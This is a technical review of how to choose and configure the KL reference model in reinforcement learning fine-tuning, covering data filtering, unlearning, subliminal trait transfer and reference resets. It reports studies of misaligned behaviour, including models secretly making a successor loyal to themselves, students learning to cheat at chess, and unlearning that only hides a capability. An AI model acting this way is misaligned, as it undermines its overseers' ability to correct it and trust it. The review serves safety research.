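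In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar project at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting harmful text, including word lists, a small fine-tuned model, and a large model given written instructions. They had no labelled documents, so they tested the detectors on text generated by language models. The large model did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms, where 1 is perfect), and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

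The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the small one. In one variant, the large model rechecked the small model's classifications. Filtering with both models slightly increased the trained model's weapons knowledge, while filtering with the small model alone reduced it. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differed too much from the generated test set, and that labelled examples may convey a subtle idea of harm better than instructions do. A developer should therefore test a detector on documents drawn from the corpus it will filter.

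Researchers trained pairs of models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data with the same number of documents. At the chosen filtering threshold, accuracy on weapons-related questions was 33.7% for the unfiltered model and 30.8% for the filtered one. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they measure accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. The other benchmarks showed no significant drop, though results for mathematics were noisy across thresholds. The researchers did no further training on these models, so they did not test the filtered one as a starting model or a reference.

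Filtering out whole documents also removes their harmless parts. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* reports that removing individual tokens works better in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

### What retraining costs

Almost all the computation needed to filter pretraining data and train a new model on it goes into the training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive filter added 0.83% to the computation. Its share of machine time was larger. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 for a full training run.

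For models of the same size, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, put a full run at about 20,000 processor-hours. Scaling that figure by the number of tokens gives a rough comparison of where a team could restart:

| Training to redo | Tokens | H100 processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 550 billion | 20,000 |
| The last stage of pretraining | 50 billion | 1,800 |
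| Supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations | 4 billion | 150 |
| A short extra stage after pretraining | 1 billion | 36 |

Starting to filter midway through training takes much less compute, but the model keeps what it learned before that point. Every filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* was trained on filtered data from the beginning, so the results do not show what filtering only the last stage would achieve. A filtered base model also needs supervised fine-tuning before it can be a sensible reference for a chat model, and the developer has to check the fine-tuning data too.

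### Removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI systems makes a model behave worse. They removed most text about AI with a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of pretraining documents. They trained other models on the unfiltered data plus generated documents in which an AI system chose either well or badly. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

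The test presented scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to itself. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action:

| Pretraining data | Base model | After fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
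| Bad examples added in a short final stage | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good examples added in a short final stage | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Filtering lowered the rate by 14 percentage points in the base model but by only 4 after the later training. The gap was about 10 points when the prompt described the finished models as AI assistants. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

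If we treat the averages as rates on a single prompt, the finished filtered model's log-odds are 0.19 nats lower than the unfiltered model's. Using it as the reference would be equivalent to 0.02 of reward at β = 0.1. Using the finished model trained on good examples in a short final stage would be equivalent to 0.11, and making that model requires no filtering and far less computation. Removing text about AI leaves a model with little information about how an AI system should act, whereas the good examples provide it. The generated documents closely matched this test's scenarios, but good examples had a similar effect on a second set of questions with no matching documents.

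Here the later training started from the filtered model. If Tice and colleagues followed the usual convention for DPO, the reference was a copy of the model from just before the DPO stage, so filtering changed both the starting model and the reference.

### When toxic data helps

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text makes a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at recognising it. Filtering out low-quality text instead made models produce more toxic text, so a general quality filter can't replace one that targets the specific kind of text to be avoided.

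Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and argue that some toxic data can make the finished model less toxic. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from the forum 4chan until these made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. These are the toxicity scores of the models' responses on one of the two test sets, on a scale from 0 to 100:

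| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to avoid toxic language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity during text generation. Stronger steering reduced toxicity further but did more damage to the model's general language ability.

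Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those ideas too. They argue that more toxic text leads the model to represent toxicity more separately. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxicity from the activations more accurately in the model trained with 25% toxic data, but only by about one percentage point on average. The benefit also has a limit, since toxicity under steering was lowest with 10% toxic data and rose beyond that.

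O'Brien and colleagues suggest how to reconcile this with their own success. Dangerous biology requires precise facts found in relatively few documents, so removing those documents keeps the model from learning them. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special facts, and a model may resist such behaviour better if it has learned to recognise it. To test this, they attacked two fine-tuned chat models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of which had been trained on data filtered to remove harmful text. Without an attack, the filtered model complied with harmful requests less often. But when the prompt contained several examples of compliance, it scored 0.85 for harmful compliance, while the unfiltered model scored 0.67.

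The results on AI text partly support this account. Adding bad examples throughout pretraining gave a lower misalignment rate after fine-tuning than leaving the data unchanged, but adding them at the end gave a much higher one. If that pattern holds more widely, unwanted text does the most damage late in training, when it also takes the least effort to filter.

Li and colleagues started all their treatments from the toxic-data model. Under the usual convention, a copy of that model after any supervised stage was also the reference for DPO. If the preference data and β are the same, the formula for the ideal end point predicts that a more toxic reference leads to a more toxic policy. The opposite happened, probably because the toxic data changed how well the starting model learned from the preferences.

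A developer should therefore judge a candidate reference by how it responds to the training prompts, regardless of its training data. The clean-data model was less toxic before further training and would make the better reference at that stage, but after DPO the model that had seen toxic data would be better. It might also be worth starting from a model that has seen toxic text and using a filtered model as the reference, but none of these studies tested that combination.

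Teams can test a filtered reference without paying for pretraining, because O'Brien et al. and Tice et al. have released their models. They could start from Tice et al.'s finished unfiltered model and train it with a reward that ignores the choice between the two actions. With the filtered model as the reference, the ideal misalignment rate is 30.8%, down from 34.9%. That change would be hard to detect because the standard errors across prompt formats are one to two percentage points. The model trained on good examples in a short final stage would be a better first test because it should lower the rate to about 15%.

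## Using an unlearned model as the reference

Unlearning suppresses or removes particular knowledge or behaviour after training. It takes far less computation than filtering the pretraining data and retraining from scratch, so it is an attractive way to get a clean reference when the flaw dates from pretraining. But the reference affects the KL penalty only through its output probabilities, and some unlearning methods ruin those probabilities on the topic they target.

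A limited search found no study that uses an unlearned model as the KL reference during reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs. The conclusions below about reinforcement learning are inferences from that work.

### Making an unlearned model

Most methods use two sets of text. The forget set contains examples of what the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains examples of what should stay. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared three methods:

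- Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well.
- Maximum entropy trains the model to treat every next token as equally likely on the forget set, with ordinary training on the retain set.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) edits the model's internal representations. When the model reads forget text, training pushes the activations of chosen layers towards a random direction. On retain text, it keeps them close to the original ones.

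In one test, Lee and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to make it unlearn Korean. The table shows the average loss per token, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to real text. The RMU figures cover a range of learning rates.

| Model | Loss on Korean | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Gradient difference | 35.1 | 5.1 |
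| Maximum entropy | 12.4 | 5.0 |
| RMU | 7.3 to 11.3 | 5.5 to 9.9 |

Guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.5, so maximum entropy left almost pure noise on Korean. Gradient difference pushed the loss much higher, typically giving the real next token a probability below one in a quadrillion, but its training didn't determine what the model should write instead. RMU left something between language and noise, and it did more damage to the model's English.

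A developer can also build a corrected distribution by subtracting one model's scores from another's. Let π₋ be a copy of the model with extra training on the forget set, and π₊ a copy without it. For each next token a after the text s,

$$\pi_\alpha(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_+(a \mid s)}{\pi_-(a \mid s)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this formula to add a capability rather than remove one. It shows that the result is the exact optimum of a KL-penalised objective in which the reward is log π₊ − log π₋ and β is 1/α.

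Suppose the original model gives an unwanted token a probability of 20% and the copy trained on the forget set gives it 60%. With the original model as both π_base and π₊, subtraction lowers the probability to 4% at α = 1 and 0.7% at α = 2. Tokens that the extra training did not affect keep their relative probabilities, so the corrected model should still write fluently about the topic.

The method is unreliable for very rare tokens. If π₊ assigns a token a probability of 1 in 10,000 and π₋ assigns it 1 in a million, setting α = 2 multiplies its probability by 10,000 before rescaling, which could make a nonsensical token one of the most likely. A developer can prevent this by excluding tokens to which the original model assigns a very low probability. The method also requires running at least two models to compute each reference probability.

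### Why noise makes a bad reference

If the reference gives all V tokens in the vocabulary equal probability, the KL divergence for one token is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \log V - H(\pi)$$

where H is the policy's entropy. Penalising this divergence therefore rewards randomness, which is why *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) treats it as entropy regularisation. On the removed topic, a policy trained towards a maximum-entropy reference minimises its penalty by writing random tokens.

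The KL penalty can pull the model strongly towards the reference's noise. Under a uniform reference, a particular 20-token refusal has a log-probability of about −249. To become as likely as all the noise combined, the refusal would need a reward advantage of 25 at β = 0.1, but a pass/fail checker offers at most 1. At β = 0.001, it would need 0.25. A uniform reference also gives a dangerous 20-token answer the same probability as the refusal, so it doesn't favour the refusal.

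A real unlearned model may be less extreme, because once a refusal has begun, the rest of it resembles retain text. The developer should sample the candidate's responses to prompts on the removed topic and read them. The developer should also compare the log-probabilities of fluent acceptable answers and unwanted ones. If the candidate makes both extremely unlikely, it has lost the ability to write about the topic.

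Gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU can all produce a candidate like this. A short round of fine-tuning on acceptable answers to forget-set prompts might repair it, though this would in effect add some safety tuning to the unlearning. Two other methods are more likely to leave a usable distribution from the start: score subtraction, and training the model to match one that never saw the forget data. But a developer who already has a model that never saw the forget data could use it as the reference directly.

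### Without a reward, the penalty is distillation

If every response earns the same reward, only the penalty is left, and the optimal policy is the reference itself. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that the penalty's gradient is the same as in reinforcement learning with this reward for each token the policy samples:

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

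Suppose the policy produces an unwanted token 20% of the time and the reference produces it 0.2% of the time. The KL term gives a reward of −4.6 for sampling that token and +0.22 for sampling the acceptable alternative, so training lowers the unwanted token's probability until it matches the reference's.

This procedure is called on-policy distillation. The policy is the student, which generates the text, and the reference is the frozen teacher, which scores it. With a task reward, the policy still copies the reference wherever the reward does not favour one output over another.

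In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) induced emergent misalignment in chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, then trained them towards an aligned teacher with no task reward. On-policy distillation reduced misalignment to about the level of the original chat models.

Here the starting model was flawed and the KL target was a separate clean model, a combination that the studies of safety-tuned references did not test. The result shows that a KL term alone can restore good answers. But the flaw was recent, the original models had already had extensive safety training, and no reward favoured the bad behaviour. An old flaw that the reward favours would be harder to remove. The clean model was also an ordinary aligned model rather than an unlearned one.

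### Clean outputs from old weights

A model can copy clean outputs while keeping a capability it no longer shows. Lee and colleagues tested this with an ideal teacher, a model trained only on English text. They trained two students to match its outputs on both English and Korean, one starting from the original bilingual weights and the other from random weights. Divergence from the teacher fell close to zero for both students.

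The researchers then trained the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens) at each of ten learning rates, and judged each model by the run that recovered the most Korean. The student with the old weights relearned Korean quickly, while the student that had started from random weights was much slower, at close to the speed of the English-only teacher. The pattern was the same in a 300-million-parameter model that was supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

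Lee and colleagues next replaced the ideal teacher with unlearned models. Producing these required labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The unlearned models relearned the missing skill quickly, which suggests that unlearning had mostly suppressed it rather than removed it. Randomly initialised students distilled from these models relearned the skill much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

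The improvement depended on the teacher. RMU gave the weakest result in arithmetic, where its teacher scored 62% on the operations it should have retained and 7% on those it should have unlearned. The maximum-entropy teacher scored 80% and 1% respectively.

A policy that keeps its old weights and trains towards an unlearned reference is much like the student with the bilingual weights. It may learn to give the reference's clean answers while keeping the capability. Reinforcement learning would probably remove even less of the capability than Lee and colleagues' distillation did, because the KL penalty applies only to the policy's own responses to the training prompts. Their distillation text covered both the retained and the forgotten skill.

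How much this matters depends on who can train the model afterwards. If the developer keeps control of the weights and only wants the model to behave well in ordinary use, suppression may be enough. If other people can fine-tune the model, they may be able to restore the capability with little data. The developer's own reinforcement learning could also restore it if the capability earns reward.

Since the reference's own weights stay frozen, a developer who needs lasting removal should spend the extra computation on the policy's starting weights.

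### Partly erasing the starting weights

Distilling into random weights costs about as much as pretraining again. Lee and colleagues propose a cheaper method called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It first unlearns the capability by an ordinary method, then damages a copy of the unlearned model's weights θ, and finally trains the damaged copy to match the undamaged one. The damage is

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + m\,s\,N$$

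where N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, m is the share of the old weights to remove, and s scales the noise. With m = 0.6 and s = 0.1, the student keeps 40% of each old weight and adds noise at 6% of its usual size. With m and s both at 1, it starts from scratch.

More damage made relearning slower but required more distillation to recover the model's other skills. In the language test, m = 0.2 was enough to slow relearning noticeably, while the arithmetic test needed at least 0.55. The noise scale mattered much less, and shrinking the weights alone also worked. During 500 steps of retraining, UNDO resisted relearning better than two other methods designed for that purpose.

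At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. At m = 0.6, recovering the retained skills took about 35% of the original training data for language and 20% for arithmetic. Lee and colleagues measured computation in training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher, so the real saving is somewhat smaller.

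UNDO was less successful on Gemma-2-2B, a published model with 2 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, but were limited to 300 million tokens of distillation, or 0.015% of the model's original training data. With m = 0.25, the model relearned the material more slowly, but other methods achieved a similar balance between forgetting and general knowledge. With m = 0.6, the model's general knowledge score fell to the level of guessing. They attribute the poor results to insufficient distillation, which seems likely given how much data the smaller models needed.

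UNDO changes the starting model, so a team could apply it to the policy before reinforcement learning and then use a copy of the result as the reference. A separate reference would help only if the starting model still showed the flaw or if training on the reward could bring it back.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Distillation can also transfer unintended traits. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, a student acquires a trait from training data that appears unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher to love cats, have it continue lists of random numbers, and remove every response that contains anything except numbers. A student fine-tuned on the remaining lists becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

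Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student sharing a starting model. When both begin from the same weights, a small training step towards any of the teacher's outputs tends to move the student towards the teacher in other ways too. In their experiments, a preference passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. An unlearned reference usually comes from the same checkpoint as the policy, so it meets this condition.

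Later work shows that a shared starting model strengthens the effect but is not always necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small models on number lists from biased teachers. Among students whose preference for the target animal ended up above that of every comparison model, the median increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, but only 0.8 points when they differed in both initial weights and the order of their training data.

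Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation with the same KL direction as the standard penalty. The students continued ordinary web text, with references to the animal screened out, while the teacher supplied probabilities for every token. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A few hundred distinct texts had about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

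Part of the signal was visible in the biased teacher's token probabilities. The teacher ranked tokens related to its favourite animal among its ten most likely choices more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. When the student trained only on those ten choices, leaving out animal names sharply reduced the transfer, although some remained when teacher and student came from the same model. A developer could therefore run a candidate reference and its parent on unrelated text and look for words whose probabilities have changed.

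More serious traits can pass in the same way. Askin and colleagues trained aligned students towards misaligned teachers, keeping the starting model fixed and changing the teacher. On-policy distillation raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 67.2% with harmless prompts and to 24.5% with mathematics problems. Transfer was just as strong when they removed misaligned responses before each update.

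In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher model to cheat at a chess game and trained students on the probabilities it gave when continuing number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In another experiment, a student learned part of an arbitrary numerical function from the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text, but learned only the answer format when it saw just the teacher's sampled words. A KL penalty also uses the reference's probabilities, so checking the reference's text alone may miss what it can pass on to the fine-tuned model.

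It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained the whole model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only in low-rank training such as LoRA. In Nief and colleagues' work, the effect also depended on the context. In one test, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 9% to 50% with the system prompt used in training, but reached only 13% with an empty prompt.

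Tang and colleagues, however, produced the effect while training every weight of a 160-million-parameter base model, so LoRA is not strictly necessary. The effect may well be weaker when developers train all the weights of a large chat model.

### Checking a reference that looks clean

A reference can answer every training prompt well and still change how the policy behaves on other prompts. A developer should test the reference on subjects far from the training task before using it, and run the same tests on the policy after training.

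These tests may not predict how much of a trait will transfer. Tang and colleagues made teachers that were about equally biased but passed on different amounts of the bias, depending on where the preference was stated in the teachers' training documents. They conclude that a developer needs to examine a teacher's training data as well as its behaviour.

An unlearned copy of the policy's own starting model has an advantage as the reference over a safety-tuned model from another developer. The copy differs from the starting model only by a short period of training on known data, while the other developer's model could carry traits that the policy has never had.

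The capability hidden in an unlearned reference is probably a smaller concern. A policy that starts from the same original weights already has it, so there is little to transfer. The risk is greater if the policy starts from weights that never had it. Lee and colleagues' randomly initialised students resisted relearning, which suggests that suppressed capabilities do not pass easily to unrelated weights. Nobody has established whether this also holds when teacher and student are closely related.

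The danger is probably smaller in reinforcement learning with a small β than in the distillation experiments. The teacher supplied the whole training signal in those experiments, whereas reinforcement learning combines a reward with a KL penalty weighted at β = 0.001.

### An early penalty against hidden traits

A KL penalty can also prevent subliminal learning if it pulls the student towards a clean model. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) calls this method liminal training. The student learns from the teacher's text as usual, with an added forward KL penalty for drifting from its starting model. The penalty stays at full strength for the first pass through the data and fades to zero over the next two.

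The experiments used five chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on mathematics solutions from teacher models that favoured a particular animal. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of naming the animal by 3.3 percentage points on average, and liminal training raised it by 0.9. The models' accuracy on mathematics rose by 23.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 22.2 with liminal training, although Llama-3-8B gained 7 points less with liminal training.

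Another experiment varied the timing of the penalty. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics solutions written in French and measured how often it answered English questions in French. Before training, it appeared to do so 5.5% of the time and solved 29.3% of the problems. The rates of French answers below are averages over the whole of training.

| When the penalty applied | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
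|---|---|---|
| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First pass, then fading (liminal training) | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Throughout | 4.3% | 38.2% |

Every run with a penalty used the starting model as the reference, so only the penalty's strength and timing varied. The effect of the early penalty lasted after the penalty ended, even though training continued on the same French text. By contrast, Soligo and colleagues found that emergent misalignment returned once the penalty stopped. The results may differ because the traits differ, but Yanagisawa and colleagues could not test this because they could not reliably transfer misalignment subliminally.

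*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that liminal training failed to stop a trait from passing between networks that classify handwritten digits. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) tested a more targeted penalty, aimed at the changes associated with the trait. This penalty cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.6% to 6.5%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

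Liminal training is hard to combine with a cleaner reference because it assumes a clean starting model and a suspect teacher. When a developer swaps the reference to remove a flaw, the starting model has that flaw, and an early penalty pulling the policy towards the starting model would help preserve it. One possible compromise is to apply that penalty only on prompts unrelated to the flaw, and to use the unlearned model as the reference on prompts where the flaw appears. The policy would then have less opportunity to pick up the unlearned model's other traits.

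## Setting up training with the new reference

A team with a cleaner model can use it only as the reference or also start training from its weights. This choice determines how far the penalty has to move the policy, and it affects the best value of β and how to read the training logs.

### Which weights to start from

Suppose again that the old model produces a flaw 20% of the time and the clean model 0.2% of the time. If the reward neither favours nor penalises the flaw, the four possible setups compare as follows:

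| Starting model | Reference | Flaw rate at the first step | Divergence at the first step | Ideal final flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| Old | Clean | 20% | 0.74 nats | 0.2% |
| Clean | Clean | 0.2% | 0 | 0.2% |
| Clean | Old | 0.2% | 0.21 nats | 20% |

The simplest arrangement is to use the clean model as both the starting point for training and the reference, because the penalty then only has to keep the flaw rare. But the team loses anything the old model learned that the clean one did not, such as the results of a long earlier run of reinforcement learning.

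If that training is too valuable to repeat, the team can keep the old weights and change only the reference. The divergence of 0.74 nats then costs the policy 0.074 of reward at β = 0.1, and the KL term starts pulling at the first update, even if every response in the batch earns the same reward. For a prompt with only two possible responses, the gradient of the training objective with respect to the log-odds ℓ of the flaw is

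$$p(1-p)\,\big[\Delta r - \beta(\ell - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

where p is the policy's current flaw rate, ℓ_ref is the reference's log-odds, and Δr is the extra reward that the flaw earns. With the old reference, the second term in the bracket starts at zero, so any reward advantage makes the flaw more common. With the clean reference, it starts at 0.48, and the flaw becomes rarer unless its reward advantage is larger than that.

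A dominant flaw is slow to remove because the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.16 at a flaw rate of 20% to only 0.01 at 99%. When the flaw is that common, it makes sense to fine-tune the old weights briefly on acceptable answers before reinforcement learning begins.

Starting from the clean weights with the old reference is the worst choice for removing the flaw, because the penalty pulls the flaw back in. This can happen by accident if a configuration file names the two checkpoints separately and someone updates only one of them. A team can also end up with a reference that matches the starting policy when they meant the two to differ. Some training libraries copy the policy as the reference by default. Others, when training with LoRA, compute the reference's probabilities by switching the added weights off, so the reference is always the model underneath. A team can check for this by measuring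 the divergence before the first update. If it is zero, the software is still using the starting policy as the reference.

When the reference differs from the starting model, the logged divergence no longer measures how far the policy has moved. It may fall while the policy drifts a long way from its starting weights, so the team should also log the divergence from the starting model. If the training software adjusts β to hold the divergence at a target, and the divergence starts above that target, the software will keep raising β until the policy has moved most of the way to the new reference.

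### Tokeniser and model family

Reinforcement learning software usually compares the policy and the reference one token at a time, so both models must split text into the same tokens. If their tokenisers differ, a developer can still compare the total log-probability each model gives to the whole response. That yields only one number per response, which makes it harder to trace the penalty to a particular part of the response during training. The two models should also use the same conversation format, or the penalty will fall partly on formatting markers.

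A clean model that shares the policy's tokeniser can still be a poor match. Suppose it differs from the policy by an average of 0.1 nats per token on ordinary answers because it phrases things differently. Over 300 tokens, the divergence comes to 30 nats, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of 3 points of reward, while the flaw contributes only 0.074. Most of the penalty would then train the policy to imitate the reference's style, and it could easily outweigh a task reward between 0 and 1.

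A reference made by lightly fine-tuning the policy's own checkpoint is usually a better choice than an equally clean model from another source. Before training, the developer can sample the starting policy's answers to ordinary prompts and measure the policy's divergence from each candidate. A good candidate differs sharply from the policy on prompts that bring out the flaw and very little on the rest.

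### Choosing beta and the prompts that carry the penalty

A developer who knows roughly how much the reward favours the flaw can calculate the β needed for a given final rate. Rearranging the log-odds identity gives

$$\beta = \frac{\Delta r}{\ell_{\mathrm{target}} - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

Suppose the flaw raises the reward by 0.3 and the clean reference produces it 0.2% of the time. Keeping the final rate at 20% requires a β of 0.06, and lowering it to 1% requires 0.19. But at β = 0.19, the 30 nats of stylistic difference would add a KL penalty of more than 5 points of reward. If no β is both large enough to control the flaw and small enough to allow learning, the team needs a reference closer to the policy or a better reward.

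As with an unlearned model, the developer can use the clean model as the reference only on prompts that bring out the flaw, and keep the old model as the reference on the others. The developer can also set β separately, with a high value on the first group and a low value on the second. Training would then push the policy less towards the clean model's style in ordinary conversation, although some of the effect would spread between prompts because the policy uses the same parameters for all of them.

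If the task dataset contains no prompts that bring out the flaw, the developer can add some and give every response to them the same reward, so that only the KL term affects training on those prompts. Some variants of GRPO discard any prompt whose responses all earn equal rewards, so the developer has to exempt the added prompts.

No published work seems to compare these arrangements in reinforcement learning. A team trying one should hold out some kinds of prompt that bring out the flaw and test whether the flaw also becomes rarer on those prompts. If it does not, the penalty has to cover a wider range of prompts.

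### Combining several references

One clean model may remove one flaw while another removes a second, or a team may want to stay fairly close to both the old model and the clean one. It can then penalise the policy for its divergence from several references at once, giving each reference a weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to one. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, derive the exact solution. It is the same as training towards a single reference:

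$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{F(x)}\prod_i \pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}(y \mid x)^{\alpha_i}$$

F(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The mixture is a weighted geometric mean of the references, so its log-odds are the weighted average of their log-odds.

With equal weights, references that produce the flaw 20% and 0.2% of the time combine into one that produces it about 2.2% of the time. Giving the clean model three quarters of the weight lowers that to 0.7%. Aminian and colleagues show that the correct mixture for forward KL is the ordinary average, which would give 10.1% with equal weights. An approximation that Le and colleagues proposed in 2024 uses a harmonic mean, which would give 0.4% with the same weights. To predict the flaw rate, a developer therefore needs to know which formula the software uses.

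A mixture of two clean models does not match the better model on each flaw. If one model produces flaw A 0.2% of the time and flaw B 20% of the time, and the other does the reverse, the mixture produces each flaw about 2.2% of the time. The mixture also rarely gives a good answer if either model rarely gives it. When one reference gives the correct solution 10% of the time and the other 0.01%, the mixture gives it only 0.3% of the time. A response with zero probability under either reference has zero probability under the mixture.

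The training software can add up the weighted penalties instead of computing the mixture, since their sum differs from the divergence to the mixture only by a constant that does not depend on the policy. In the example of 20% and 0.2%, this constant is 0.09 nats, so the logged penalty never falls to zero. The coefficients also add together, so a team that keeps its old penalty at β = 0.1 and adds another towards the clean model at β = 0.1 is training towards the equal mixture at β = 0.2.

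In 2024, Chegini and colleagues proposed averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and using the result as a single reference. This takes less compute than running several references. No simple formula gives the averaged model's flaw rate, so the team would have to measure it.

Aminian and colleagues also prove that the loss from an imperfect reward model shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of human comparisons. Their proof assumes rewards have a fixed upper limit and the compared responses come from the combined reference. A team that changes the reference and keeps its old reward model breaks the second assumption. Collecting some comparisons of the new reference's responses would bring the setup closer to the one they analysed.

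### Resetting the reference during training

Some recipes periodically replace the reference with the current policy. This resets the divergence to zero, so the policy can keep improving when the old penalty would have held it back.

As with the two rounds of *Safe RLHF*, k stages that each reach their optimum give the same result as one stage with the original reference and a coefficient of β/k. Suppose a clean reference produces the flaw 0.2% of the time, β is 0.1, and the flaw raises the reward by 0.3. The flaw then appears 4% of the time after one stage, 45% after two, and 94% after three. A team that starts with a clean reference and resets it between stages therefore has to raise β in proportion to the number of stages to keep the same protection.

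When training starts from the old weights, resetting the reference too early causes a different problem. If the reset happens when the policy has closed only half the gap in log-odds, the new reference has a flaw rate of 2.2%. If the reward does not depend on the flaw, nothing in the later training reduces that rate further.

Despite the equivalence, resets can work better than a smaller β. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarise posts from Reddit. They treated a large reward model as the true judge of quality, used it to label comparisons, and trained a smaller reward model on those labels. The policies saw only the smaller model's scores. These are the rates at which the large model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary:

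| Policy | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference improved the policy more than a weaker penalty can explain. With Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues compared a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets every 200 steps at β = 0.3, which are equivalent after five stages under the formula. At about that point, the two policies had similar scores from the smaller reward model, but the policy trained with resets scored much higher on true quality. Lowering β on the equivalent schedule while keeping the original reference also helped, but less than resets did.

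Their explanation is that the policy's score rises quickly within each stage and then levels off. If training continues past that point, the policy settles in a region where small changes to its weights barely affect the score. The smaller reward model was also more accurate on the responses the policy produced there. The next stage starts from this region, and the penalty keeps the policy near it. Longer stages worked better but took more computation.

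The advantage did not carry over to a second task, general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. With resets, Qwen models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2%, while with a fixed reference they scored 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. In three repetitions with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, resets led to a higher score only once.

All these runs started with a copy of the policy as the reference, and were evaluated on overall quality rather than any particular flaw. A reward model that is more accurate on average can still consistently favour one flaw, and each reset then makes that flaw more common. One safeguard would be to keep the clean model as a permanent second reference with half the weight. In the example above, the flaw would then reach 28% after three stages instead of 94%, and would level off at 45% with more stages. These figures are calculated for the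 ideal optimum, and nobody seems to have tested the safeguard in training.

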